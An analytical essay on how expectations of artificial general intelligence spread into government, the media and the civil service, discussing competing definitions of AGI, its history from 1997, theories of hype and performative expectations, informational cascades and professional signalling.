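# How expectations of artificial general intelligence spread among policymakers, media and civil servants

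## What is expected, by whom, and since when

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people can do, though no definition has won general agreement. Until about 2023, most of the people who expected such systems soon were in a small technical community, with a handful of companies and donors around it. The expectation has since spread to parliaments, ministries and newsrooms, and it reached American law in the defence act of December 2025. The act orders the Pentagon to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", which must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. When lawmakers unveiled the bill, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the committee's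 subject as the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI.

A few other terms recur in these debates. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every mental task. *Transformative AI* means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky defined that term in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and deliberately included systems that lack many human abilities and so might not count as AGI. A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when AGI or a similar system will arrive, so someone with "short timelines" expects it within a few years. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "AGI-pilled" is slang for taking seriously the idea that AGI will arrive soon.

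### What an official may mean by "AGI"

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The yardstick is paid work. It leaves open which tasks count and how much "most" is, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out. Theirs is a report from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation with long ties to the US government. (Language models drafted most of its prose, and the human researchers directed and checked them.)

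A second definition is based on cognitive abilities rather than jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI once it equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, and tests AI systems on them with tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. A score of 100 percent is AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their definition is not economic and does not directly predict automation.

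The third definition is purely financial. According to *The Myth of AGI* by Hanna and Bender (2025), two prominent critics of the industry, a leaked agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

Suppose a system does most office work better than the staff but forgets everything overnight, and engineers get round this by giving it its own notes each morning. It might well be AGI under OpenAI's charter. It could not score above 90 percent on the second definition, and whether it met the third would depend on sales. Three visitors who tell a minister to expect "AGI by 2030" may therefore be forecasting different things.

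Some researchers at Google DeepMind, one of the two companies that have worked longest towards AGI, prefer not to use a single cut-off. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a system on ten mental faculties and reporting what share of a representative sample of adults it beats on each. People use "human-level" to mean either beating half the sample on all ten or beating 99 percent of it, which is much harder.

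A predicted date for AGI can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when products and workplaces use it widely, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The wording of the question matters even when the same people answer. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, while for full automation of labour it was 2116.

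RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises offer some evidence of how far this confusion affects policy advice. Participants face a national crisis that is also a step towards transformative AI, and work through it with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Sarma and colleagues report that recommendations in the 2024 exercises varied dramatically with how participants defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. Because definitions and perceived lead times varied together, the exercises do not isolate the effect of the definition. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of such simulations for policymakers, executives, academics and foreign partners.

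Critics think somebody benefits from the vagueness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate definitions fitted to their own plans. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), describes an "illusion of consensus" in which speakers assume that everyone knows what the goal is and agrees that it is good (interview in Hendrix, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, 2025). This seems right, but vagueness cannot explain everything. Sarma and colleagues find that timelines have become shorter under several different definitions, and that people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still disagree sharply.

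### Four claims that travel together

People who say "AGI is coming" usually mean some mixture of four claims: that AGI is possible, that it is near, that it will transform society, and that it is dangerous. If AGI is near, it must be possible, but otherwise none of the claims follows from another, and most combinations have supporters.

People can think AGI is possible without thinking it is near. When Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote that AGI was "not too far off", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied "I seriously doubt it" and complained that Legg had quietly lowered the bar since the two had last discussed it in public. Yet Marcus co-authored the Hendrycks definition of AGI, which suggests he thinks AGI is possible. Other people think AGI has already arrived. Some prominent computer scientists have said so of language models, according to Scientific American's *In the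 Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, and anyone who agrees has to accept that AGI came without overturning society at once. The writer Jasmine Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, similarly expects that a company will declare AGI, people will argue online about whether it counts, and the world outside will look much as it did the day before.

AI could also become dangerous before AGI arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues list "pandemic AI", able to engineer new and infectious pathogens, among the systems that could come earlier. People who expect AGI very soon, and expect it to change everything, can also welcome it. In January 2025 the investor Masayoshi Son, standing beside President Trump at the White House, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and called this the beginning of "our golden age".

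These four claims need different evidence. Test scores are evidence of nearness, but they provide little evidence of how fast firms will reorganise. Economic history is a better guide to that: American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. Danger depends on what systems tend to do and who has them, as well as on what they can do. An official who sees an impressive demonstration learns something about the second claim, but may come away believing all four.

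### The people involved

The company leaders who appear most often are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Sun notes that Amodei avoids the term "AGI", which he finds too "religious" and "sci-fi", and says "powerful AI" instead. Safety researchers at these companies, universities and nonprofits study how advanced AI could cause harm and how to keep it under control. Funders pay for much of the work done outside the companies. Open Philanthropy, for example, commissioned one of the most influential forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive.

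On the government side, legislators write laws and question witnesses, while ministers set policy and defend it in public. Career civil servants brief them, stay on when they leave, and staff specialist bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January on a meeting where two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, discussed AGI with experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and industry. The agenda included warning signs of more general and autonomous systems, and "no-regrets" steps the government could take.

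Journalists introduce artificial general intelligence to everyone else, often hastily. Sun complains of news articles that spell out "AGI", insert a short definition between dashes and move on.

The groups overlap. A leading safety researcher (Yoshua Bengio), a funder (Jaan Tallinn), a former chief executive of Google (Eric Schmidt) and a well-known sceptic (Gary Marcus) co-wrote the Hendrycks definition.

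### From the margins to late 2026

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, but hardly anyone noticed. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with the working title "Real AI". He thought the title was too provocative and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he didn't love the suggestion.

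AGI was then a slightly disreputable subject. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel recalls helping to organise a first workshop near Washington in 2006, which was free and largely funded by a colleague. He says he discovered there that many AI researchers were "secretly harboring AGI interests" but kept quiet for fear of their reputations. Goertzel has a stake in the story, and he acknowledges that a main goal of spreading the word was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. An annual conference followed from 2008. In 2010 Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind with AGI as its mission, according to TIME.

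OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. Two public appeals followed in the spring.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated March 22, 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It has 31,810 signatures. The letter claims that current systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and its footnote to that claim cites only work from companies whose research it sought to pause. The sources are OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by researchers at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI.

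The second appeal, published on May 30, 2023, is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories, along with the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement gives no date and does not mention AGI, so signatories took a position only on the danger. That probably helped to attract such a mixed group, but readers could easily take the signatures as support for the view that AGI was near, which some signatories may not have held.

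British ministers hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. By 2025 the Future of Life Institute was calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its statement has gathered 134,015 signatures. Companies were also shifting towards the term "superintelligence". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Altman increasingly prefers it as the name of the goal. Altman's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, keeps AGI in the mission statement but no longer defines it. Alarm spread through Congress in September 2026.

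By then AI systems had changed a great deal. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sarma and colleagues report that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 was nearly five hours, above an already exponential trend. In February 2026 OpenAI described its new GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". How much closer such results bring AGI depends on the definition used. Programming skill counts for a good deal under OpenAI's charter but for much less under the Hendrycks definition, which gives the same weight to abilities such as storing new memories.

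### Three explanations for the spread

The simplest explanation is that AI systems became much more capable, and officials and journalists noticed and changed their minds. If this explains most of the change, expectations of AGI should shift after new results, people who work closely with the systems should tend to change their minds first, and disappointing results should lower expectations again.

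Another explanation is that companies and funders promoted the belief because it served them. Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, the data-centre project that Son announced at the White House, and a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the same charge against people who warn of catastrophe, and says they have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. If this explanation is right, belief should be strongest where money, access and staff are concentrated, whatever the latest models can do.

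The last is professional advantage. In some circles, talking seriously about AGI marks a person as informed and worth hiring or inviting. Sun calls the term a "shibboleth", a word that shows who belongs, and thinks it is better understood through faith, field-building and group membership than as a technical milestone. In 2006 the professional incentive was to hide an interest in AGI, and Goertzel's researchers did so. If the incentive has since reversed, some people may now feign an interest, and what they say in public is likely to differ from what they say in private.

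All three explanations can be partly true, even for the same person. ChatGPT was evidence of what language models could do, and it was also a company's product. An official who saw a demonstration at an AI company in 2023 saw something real, which the company had chosen to show, and returned to the office knowing more about the technology than colleagues did. It is hard to say how much each explanation contributed to any later change of mind, and much of the available evidence fits more than one. Knowing this would not settle whether the expectation is correct, since companies can promote true claims and people can build careers on them.

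## Theories of how technological expectations gain force

Since the early 1990s, a field called the sociology of expectations has studied why some promises about technology take hold and others do not. Its researchers define an "expectation" as a public statement about a technology's future that changes what people do now. They mostly set aside whether a forecast is correct and study how people use it, for example to win money or spur rivals to act. Economists have a different account, in which beliefs can spread without any promises because people watch one another.

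### From promise to requirement

In *Promising technology* (1993), Van Lente argued that promises about a technology turn into requirements, drawing on three case studies at different scales. Inside the chemical company AKZO, expectations shaped the agenda of a research project and protected it. In membrane technology, a social world formed around something that was still only a possibility. The worldwide race for high-definition television illustrated the pull of technological promises in western culture generally.

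A technological expectation starts as a vague claim that a technology could do something valuable, which commits nobody to anything. If enough people find the claim credible, it gets on to agendas, for example when a research council invites proposals or a ministry asks for a briefing. People then work out what would have to happen for the promise to come true, such as faster chips or more trained staff. This list is much more specific than the promise, and it justifies a protected space, meaning money and time in which a team can work without showing results yet. What began as an option is now a requirement, because the team has to deliver and an organisation that stayed out has to explain why. The first results prompt new promises, and the cycle starts again. The gap between the promise and the actual work may narrow from one round to the next, but it doesn't always.

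The defence act of December 2025 is an unusually literal example of the last step. It requires Pentagon officials to set up a committee on AGI and report to Congress by a set deadline, whatever they think of AGI and however soon they expect it. This step is probably the theory's most useful idea for explaining what governments do, because it means that an expectation can shape the work of people who do not share it.

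Sociologists call statements about the future *performative* when they help bring about what they describe. Nerlich (2017), in a blog post for the University of Nottingham, explains that people describe a future in a certain way, others respond by doing things such as investing, and those actions bring that future closer. The usual reference for the idea is an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. According to Barkett's summary in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely that somebody will fulfil the promise.

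Expectations can change what people do even when the results fall short. Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, studied the enthusiasm for hydrogen and fuel cells. Firms had been in a "waiting game", each holding back until others moved, until the hype prompted them to act. They then competed both to innovate and to make the boldest claims, and disappointment followed. According to the Expectations Network, which scholars in the field set up in 2002, as fields like stem cells and nanotechnology mature, the early hype often turns out to have been far out of proportion to the results.

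One weakness of this work is selection, since people took up the promise in all three of van Lente's cases and in the case of hydrogen. Learning what gives a promise force would also require a sample of promises that were made to ministries and then forgotten. Without one, it's hard to say whether good promotion, good evidence or luck made the difference. Joly and Le Renard (2021) observe that promises create a horizon on which a new technology "appears as a necessity". Many people now talk about AGI this way, but a technology can also appear necessary because it works.

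### Shared pictures of a desirable future

In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term *sociotechnical imaginary* for the broader picture of a good society into which promises about individual technologies fit. They defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. Their original cases were the United States and South Korea, whose governments tied nuclear power to different futures. The American government presented its vision through the "Atoms for Peace" programme, while South Korea's vision was about national development.

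Under this definition, many people must hold the vision, and institutions must back it publicly through speeches, budgets and official plans. The vision must also include a view of how people ought to live, so a forecast alone does not qualify. Barkett adds that once an imaginary is established, people stop noticing its assumptions, and one possible future starts to look like the only one. *Shaping the future*, a review of the concept by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, describes how shared visions shape technologies, which then shape how a society imagines its future.

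Stephen Hilgartner calls a new vision in its early stage a *vanguard vision*. The people closest to a technology project this future and claim the authority to decide which futures are possible and which are desirable. A vanguard vision differs from an imaginary mainly in how widely others have adopted it. At the start of 2023, AGI was clearly a vanguard vision. Calling it an imaginary today would require evidence that institutions outside the companies have adopted it as their own.

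The defence act is some evidence of that, but a legislature can order the military to study AGI without wanting AGI. The concept also fits AGI imperfectly, because imaginaries are *desirable* futures and much of what officials have heard about AGI since 2023 concerns human extinction. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well. Their success is hard to explain with any theory that starts from attractive promises.

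### "Deep hype"

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to cover both hopeful and frightening stories about AGI with one concept. Ordinary hype forms around a product or a breakthrough. Attention rises, investors hurry in before the chance passes, and disappointment follows within a few years if the product fails. *Deep hype* is a long-running version built on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check such a promise now, so people are never quite disappointed and continue to give it money and attention. Frightening forecasts sustain deep hype as much as hopeful ones, since both make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable and make its developers seem like its natural guardians.

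In this account, uncertainty keeps the process going. Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of it. The first four in the table concern the technology itself, and the other five its effects.

| Kind of uncertainty | What stays open | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual | What "general" means | Most papers on AGI leave it undefined |
| Application | What people would use AGI for | Demis Hassabis on curing diseases, finding new energy sources and colonising the galaxy |
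| Temporal | When it will arrive | Sam Altman in September 2024: superintelligence in "a few thousand days" |
| Value | How it would make money | The reported $100 billion profit benchmark of OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Governance | Who should control it, and how strictly | Altman and Gary Marcus giving the US Senate different advice in May 2023 |
| Economic | What happens to jobs, prices and inequality | Altman: the price of many goods will "eventually fall dramatically" |
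| Geopolitical | Which country gains | Talk of an "AGI arms race" between the US and China |
| Existential | Whether it rescues humanity or destroys it | Ben Goertzel on uploading minds, against warnings of extinction |
| Ethical | Whether there is a duty to build it | The investor Marc Andreessen: slowing AI down will cost lives |

Venture investors look for companies that have no profits yet but a small chance of enormous growth, so a vague promise with no upper limit suits them. A vague promise also survives setbacks better than a narrow one. A company that promises an insulin delivery device has little left to sell if the device doesn't work, whereas a company that promises general intelligence can change the product, the date or the definition.

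Belsunces Gonçalves's concept seems right for a fair number of AGI claims, but it fits some much better than others. Nobody can check today whether AGI will lead to the colonisation of the galaxy, but people can hold forecasters to specific dates. The same paper quotes Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Hassabis's 2025 statement that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030". Dario Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer fits the concept better, because hardly any outcome would contradict it.

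More seriously, the argument assumes part of its conclusion. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but also describes its feasibility as strongly controversial. If AGI turns out to be feasible, many of the same statements were forecasts by people with something to sell, rather than fictions. The paper also allows that evidence may partly explain expectations of AGI. OpenAI researchers suggested in 2020 that larger models perform better, and Belsunces Gonçalves accepts that ChatGPT's success reinforced this claim and made visions of AGI more credible.

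The evidence is thin for conclusions this broad. Belsunces Gonçalves describes it as "a series of statements and documents" from leading figures, without saying how many there were or giving a rule for choosing them. ChatGPT was used to help find some of them. The paper quotes roughly ten to twenty texts by promoters. It has no data on readers, so its claim that deep hype sways the US government and public opinion is a hypothesis.

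### Two essays by chief executives

Barkett examines even fewer texts, but much more closely. The first is Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published on September 23, 2024 and about a thousand words long. The second is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October and about ten times as long. Altman writes in short declarations, while Amodei hedges and goes into technical detail, but Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both.

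In the *self-exemption move*, the writer rejects the role of prophet and then adopts it. Amodei opens by explaining that Anthropic has said so little about the benefits of AI because he does not want to sound like a propagandist and dislikes company leaders who talk about AGI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then forecasts the cure of most infectious diseases, a doubling of the human lifespan and the lasting victory of liberal democracy. Altman's equivalent is to concede briefly that the story will not be entirely positive.

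*Teleological naturalization* means presenting AGI as the next stage of history, although it results from decisions by particular firms and investors. Altman describes history as moving from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and reduces decades of disputed research and enormous spending to three words, "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that AI will help humanity get to where it "was already headed" sooner.

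In *qualified acknowledgment*, the writer admits a problem and makes it part of the optimistic story. Altman raises the loss of jobs and then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. He still guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, and says he is open to 1,000 years.

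The fourth move, *implicit indispensability*, relies on what the writers leave out. Neither mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and Anthropic's name appears only twice in Amodei's essay. But "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company, and the writers describe no way to reach the promised future except through firms like theirs.

Barkett argues that rivals with different cultures have good reason to sound different, so if these two companies sound similar, it must be at least partly because of their shared position. Both are at the technical frontier, have enormous commercial stakes and face few settled rules, and a story of inevitable progress helps any firm in that position. Barkett concedes that imitation and common market pressures may also explain some of the similarity.

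I'd put more weight on those than the paper does­

The two texts are less independent than they look, since they belong to the same genre and came out weeks apart, and Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Essays by the leaders of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would make a better test, and Barkett lists them as future work. The categories can also fit opposite cases, because a writer who ignores risk looks like a propagandist and one who discusses it has made a qualified acknowledgment. For the self-exemption move, Barkett responds to this problem by asking whether a caveat narrows the claims that follow. By that standard, Amodei's five limits seem to be a partial exception.

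Barkett says plainly that the method cannot establish how audiences received the essays. Plenty of civil servants have probably never opened either one.

In a third study of texts, with a much larger sample, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims that often lacked support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. They excluded blogs and books, although they note that such publications dominate the debate. Their findings therefore cover the academic literature, and the arguments that officials encountered may be better or worse.

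### What AI specialists said about earlier booms

*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, combines documents from the AI booms of 1960–1975 and 1980–1990 with interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly about the years 2017 to 2019.

The specialists said hype could harm their research, because people came to hope for or fear more than researchers could deliver, but many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds. Some were "romantics" who wanted to advance AI as a science, while others tailored their proposals to whatever the government was funding. These admissions are direct evidence for the promotion explanation, and the specialists had little reason to invent them. Researchers who exaggerate a little in grant applications because everyone else does also make promotion look more ordinary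 than it does in the accounts of venture capital.

The usual history of AI has two "winters", in the mid-1970s and early 1990s, when promises failed and investors left. Galanos thinks the metaphor is misleading. AI is a bundle of techniques, and work on many of them continued through the winters. Hype also moved from one social group to another, sometimes under a new name, rather than simply fading. If that is right, investors could become disappointed while officials grew more excited, and a single measure of "AI hype" would miss the shift from one group to the other.

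Galanos completed the thesis in February 2022, before ChatGPT, and reported that governments then understood AI as a narrow technical field with little or no connection to the old ambition of replicating intelligence. Funders had contributed to this view because they wanted industrial and military applications and had little interest in artificial brains. Public figures without technical training were already promoting utopian and catastrophic visions of AI, but these visions circulated for years before they gained much influence in government. This suggests that promotion needed something else to succeed, and ChatGPT is the obvious candidate.

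### Comparisons with religion and conspiracy theories

In October 2025 *MIT Technology Review* compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. The following month *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) compared it to a prophecy of the end times. In the reading of Lindsay, who studies technology and international security at Georgia Tech, the AGI story follows the plot of such a prophecy, in which a godlike machine arrives on a foretold date, the faithful upload their minds and live for ever, and everyone else faces catastrophe. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University traces the story to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially Vernor Vinge's "Singularity", and calls it a mythology that many builders and funders of modern AI took seriously.

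Lindsay also makes an argument about incentives, which holds without the religious comparison. AI companies gain from the promise of AGI and may gain from safety rules that burden smaller competitors. Defence contractors and procurement offices gain from the fear that China will develop AGI first.

The comparison cannot show that a belief is false, because a warning can resemble a prophecy and still be correct. Lindsay gives an example, though he does not draw this conclusion from it. The investor Peter Thiel uses the language of the Antichrist against the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and climate change is real. An origin in fiction does not show that a belief is false either. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one.

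Lindsay goes further and puts the chance of AGI, defined as a single system that exceeds people in every cognitive area, at approximately zero by 2027, 2030 or even 2041. Lindsay's main reason is that computers don't "give a damn", so they cannot make the commitments on which human judgement depends. This argument is about the nature of machines, and its strength doesn't depend on whether expectations of AGI resemble religion.

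Comparisons of AGI expectations to conspiracy theories and religious prophecy are useful mainly for suggesting what to look for. Believers in a conspiracy theory tend to treat contrary evidence as further proof of the plot, and some religious movements have survived a failed prophecy by choosing a new date. Researchers can check whether people who expected AGI by a certain year changed their minds after disappointing results, and whether they did so as readily as after good ones.

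### Copying without a promoter

Social learning is a rival to all of these accounts. Officials might come to expect AGI because they see other sensible people expecting it. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that learning from others in this way can lead people to the wrong conclusion even if everyone is rational and honest. They called this process an *informational cascade*, in which one person after another copies earlier choices and disregards what they privately know.

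Suppose officials decide one after another whether AGI is near enough to plan for. At first, yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each official has one piece of private evidence, perhaps from an afternoon with a new model, and it points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier officials decided, but not why. If an official's own evidence exactly offsets what the earlier decisions suggest, the official follows their own evidence.

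The first official has only their own evidence and follows it. The second also follows their own evidence, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out if they conflict. If the first two said yes and the third's evidence points to no, there are two pieces of evidence for yes and one against, so yes still has a 70% chance of being right. The third official should therefore say yes whatever their own evidence shows. The fourth official learns nothing new from that choice, so they face the same problem and also say yes, as does everyone afterwards.

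| Evidence of the first two officials | Probability | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone copies the right answer |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone copies the wrong answer |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | The next two officials start afresh |

Disagreements only postpone the outcome, so the share of cascades that are wrong is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. They also start quickly: 82% of the time, one has begun once four officials have chosen. (In the 1992 paper undecided people toss a coin, which makes early choices less informative and raises the share of wrong cascades to about 25%.)

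An official working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, while 21 officials who pooled their evidence and took a majority vote would be wrong only about 3% of the time. Copying is therefore sensible for each individual, but it means the group uses almost none of what its members know.

Outsiders can badly overestimate the evidence behind agreement among officials. If 21 officials, each with a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, independently reached the same answer, the odds that they were right would be about 50 million to one. If the last 19 had copied the first two, the odds would be a little over five to one. A journalist who reports that "everyone in government now takes this seriously" may be relying on the judgement of only two people.

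Cascades are also fragile, even after hundreds of officials have joined. Suppose a new public report points against the majority's choice and is as reliable as one official's private evidence. The balance of evidence for that choice falls from two pieces to one, so the next official whose private evidence also points against it will act on that evidence rather than follow the others.

Unlike the officials in the model, real officials explain their reasons to one another, read the same reports and keep getting fresh evidence from new systems. Explaining their reasons makes cascades less likely. But 21 officials who all saw the same company's demonstration do not have 21 independent pieces of evidence, so a vote among them would be much less accurate than 97%. The model also leaves out concern for reputation, such as saying yes to impress an employer, which is the subject of signalling theory.

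Promotion and copying can work together. To start a cascade, a company needs to persuade only the first few officials, and the rest then copy them.

### How to tell the theories apart

If officials are learning from evidence alone, their views should change as new results come in, and separate groups that see the same results should end up with similar views. Officials should also be able to name the result that persuaded them.

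The cascade model differs on the last two points. If it is right, later converts should mostly cite other people's judgements, and groups that cannot observe one another could reach opposite conclusions from equally good evidence. A modest public disappointment could reverse a consensus that looked solid. Anonymous surveys help to distinguish copying from professional signalling, because people in a cascade think the majority is probably right and so should give the same answer in private as in public, while people who are signalling may not.

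Van Lente's theory predicts that committees, budgets and reporting deadlines will continue after the officials responsible have lost interest or become sceptical, and that those officials will justify the work by pointing to obligations and competitors. Explanations based on learning or copying give little reason to expect this.

The theory of imaginaries is best tested by comparing countries, because the same models are available in London, Brussels and Washington. If governments fit AGI into different pictures of the good society, in line with their older technology policies, something besides the models is shaping their response. If official documents instead repeat the companies' own picture, which leaves out investors and competitors, that would suggest that a vanguard vision has spread.

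Deep hype makes the riskiest prediction, which is that promoters should keep attracting money and attention after a forecast fails, while the date moves back or the definition changes. A clear failure followed by a lasting loss of funding would be strong evidence against it. Continued funding while the systems keep improving would be only weak evidence for it, since investors who were responding to the evidence would also keep investing.

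## Talk about AGI as a professional signal

Another reason to talk about AGI is that it can make the speaker look good. An adviser who can explain why the latest model matters and predict the year AGI will arrive seems to have read the right things and met the right people. Economists call this a *signal*, an observable act from which other people infer something they cannot observe, such as competence or inside knowledge.

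### When talk tells listeners something

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) sets out the theory for employers who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. They can see how much education the applicant has, and Spence assumes that education takes less effort and money for more productive people. Without that difference, everyone facing the same wages would choose the same amount of education, and employers would learn nothing from it. A signal can separate two groups only if its benefit outweighs the effort and money it requires for one group but not for the other.

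The main drawbacks of talking about AGI are probably the hours it takes to keep up and the risk of a follow-up question that the speaker can't answer. Both are greater for people who don't follow the technology. Suppose passing for an insider is worth 10, and the drawbacks of talking convincingly about AGI amount to 4 for people who follow the technology and 14 for people who don't. Those who follow it gain 6 by speaking. The others would lose 4, so they keep quiet, and a listener can tell the two groups apart by who talks about AGI.

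Then podcasts and newsletters make the vocabulary easy to pick up, and the effort of talking about AGI falls to 2 for people who follow the technology and 6 for people who don't. The second group still needs three times as much effort, but they now have a net gain of 4 from speaking. Everyone therefore speaks, and listeners can't tell from the talk who follows the technology.

Listeners eventually notice this. In Spence's model, employers see how their recruits perform and revise their beliefs about education, which changes the wages they offer and so what the next applicants do. The same can happen with AGI. Suppose a policy circle has 100 people, 50 of whom follow the technology, and silence earns nothing. If everyone talks about AGI, only half the speakers are well informed, so talking is worth 5 rather than 10. That is less than the cost of 6, so some of the uninformed stop talking. Their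 number stops falling when about 33 of the 50 are still talking. About 60% of speakers are then informed, talking is worth 6, and an uninformed person does equally well by talking or staying silent.

In that circle, talking about AGI earns little admiration because most people do it. But only uninformed people stay silent, so silence counts heavily against a person. People could therefore feel obliged to have a view on AGI long after it stops impressing others.

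AI may itself be making it easier to talk fluently about AGI. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Nobody knows how many of them ask it about AGI, but anyone can use a chatbot to prepare a decent paragraph on timelines before a meeting.

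How much signalling a group expects can also be arbitrary. In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half that. An employer who pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education, and 1 to everyone else, sorts the workers perfectly if the required amount is between 1 and 2 units. If the requirement were lower, the less productive workers would meet it too, and if it were higher, nobody would. A requirement of 1.9 costs the more productive workers far more than a requirement of 1.1, but the employer learns nothing extra from it. Groups that expect a lot of AGI jargon may likewise be no better informed than groups that expect a little.

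### When talking about AGI harmed a reputation

For years, talking about AGI counted against the speaker. On *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), Shane Legg recalled that 10 to 12 years earlier the idea was "lunatic fringe", and that people in the field, some of whom later applied for jobs at DeepMind, would roll their eyes and walk away. *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that in 2014 pursuing AGI was "cancelable" and people were afraid to talk to him. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman*, Altman says that after OpenAI announced itself at the end of 2015, an eminent AI scientist privately messaged reporters to say that talk of AGI was ridiculous.

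Founders like to tell stories about when nobody believed in them, so these recollections may be somewhat exaggerated. But they fit what Ben Goertzel said in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, about researchers who hid their interest in AGI.

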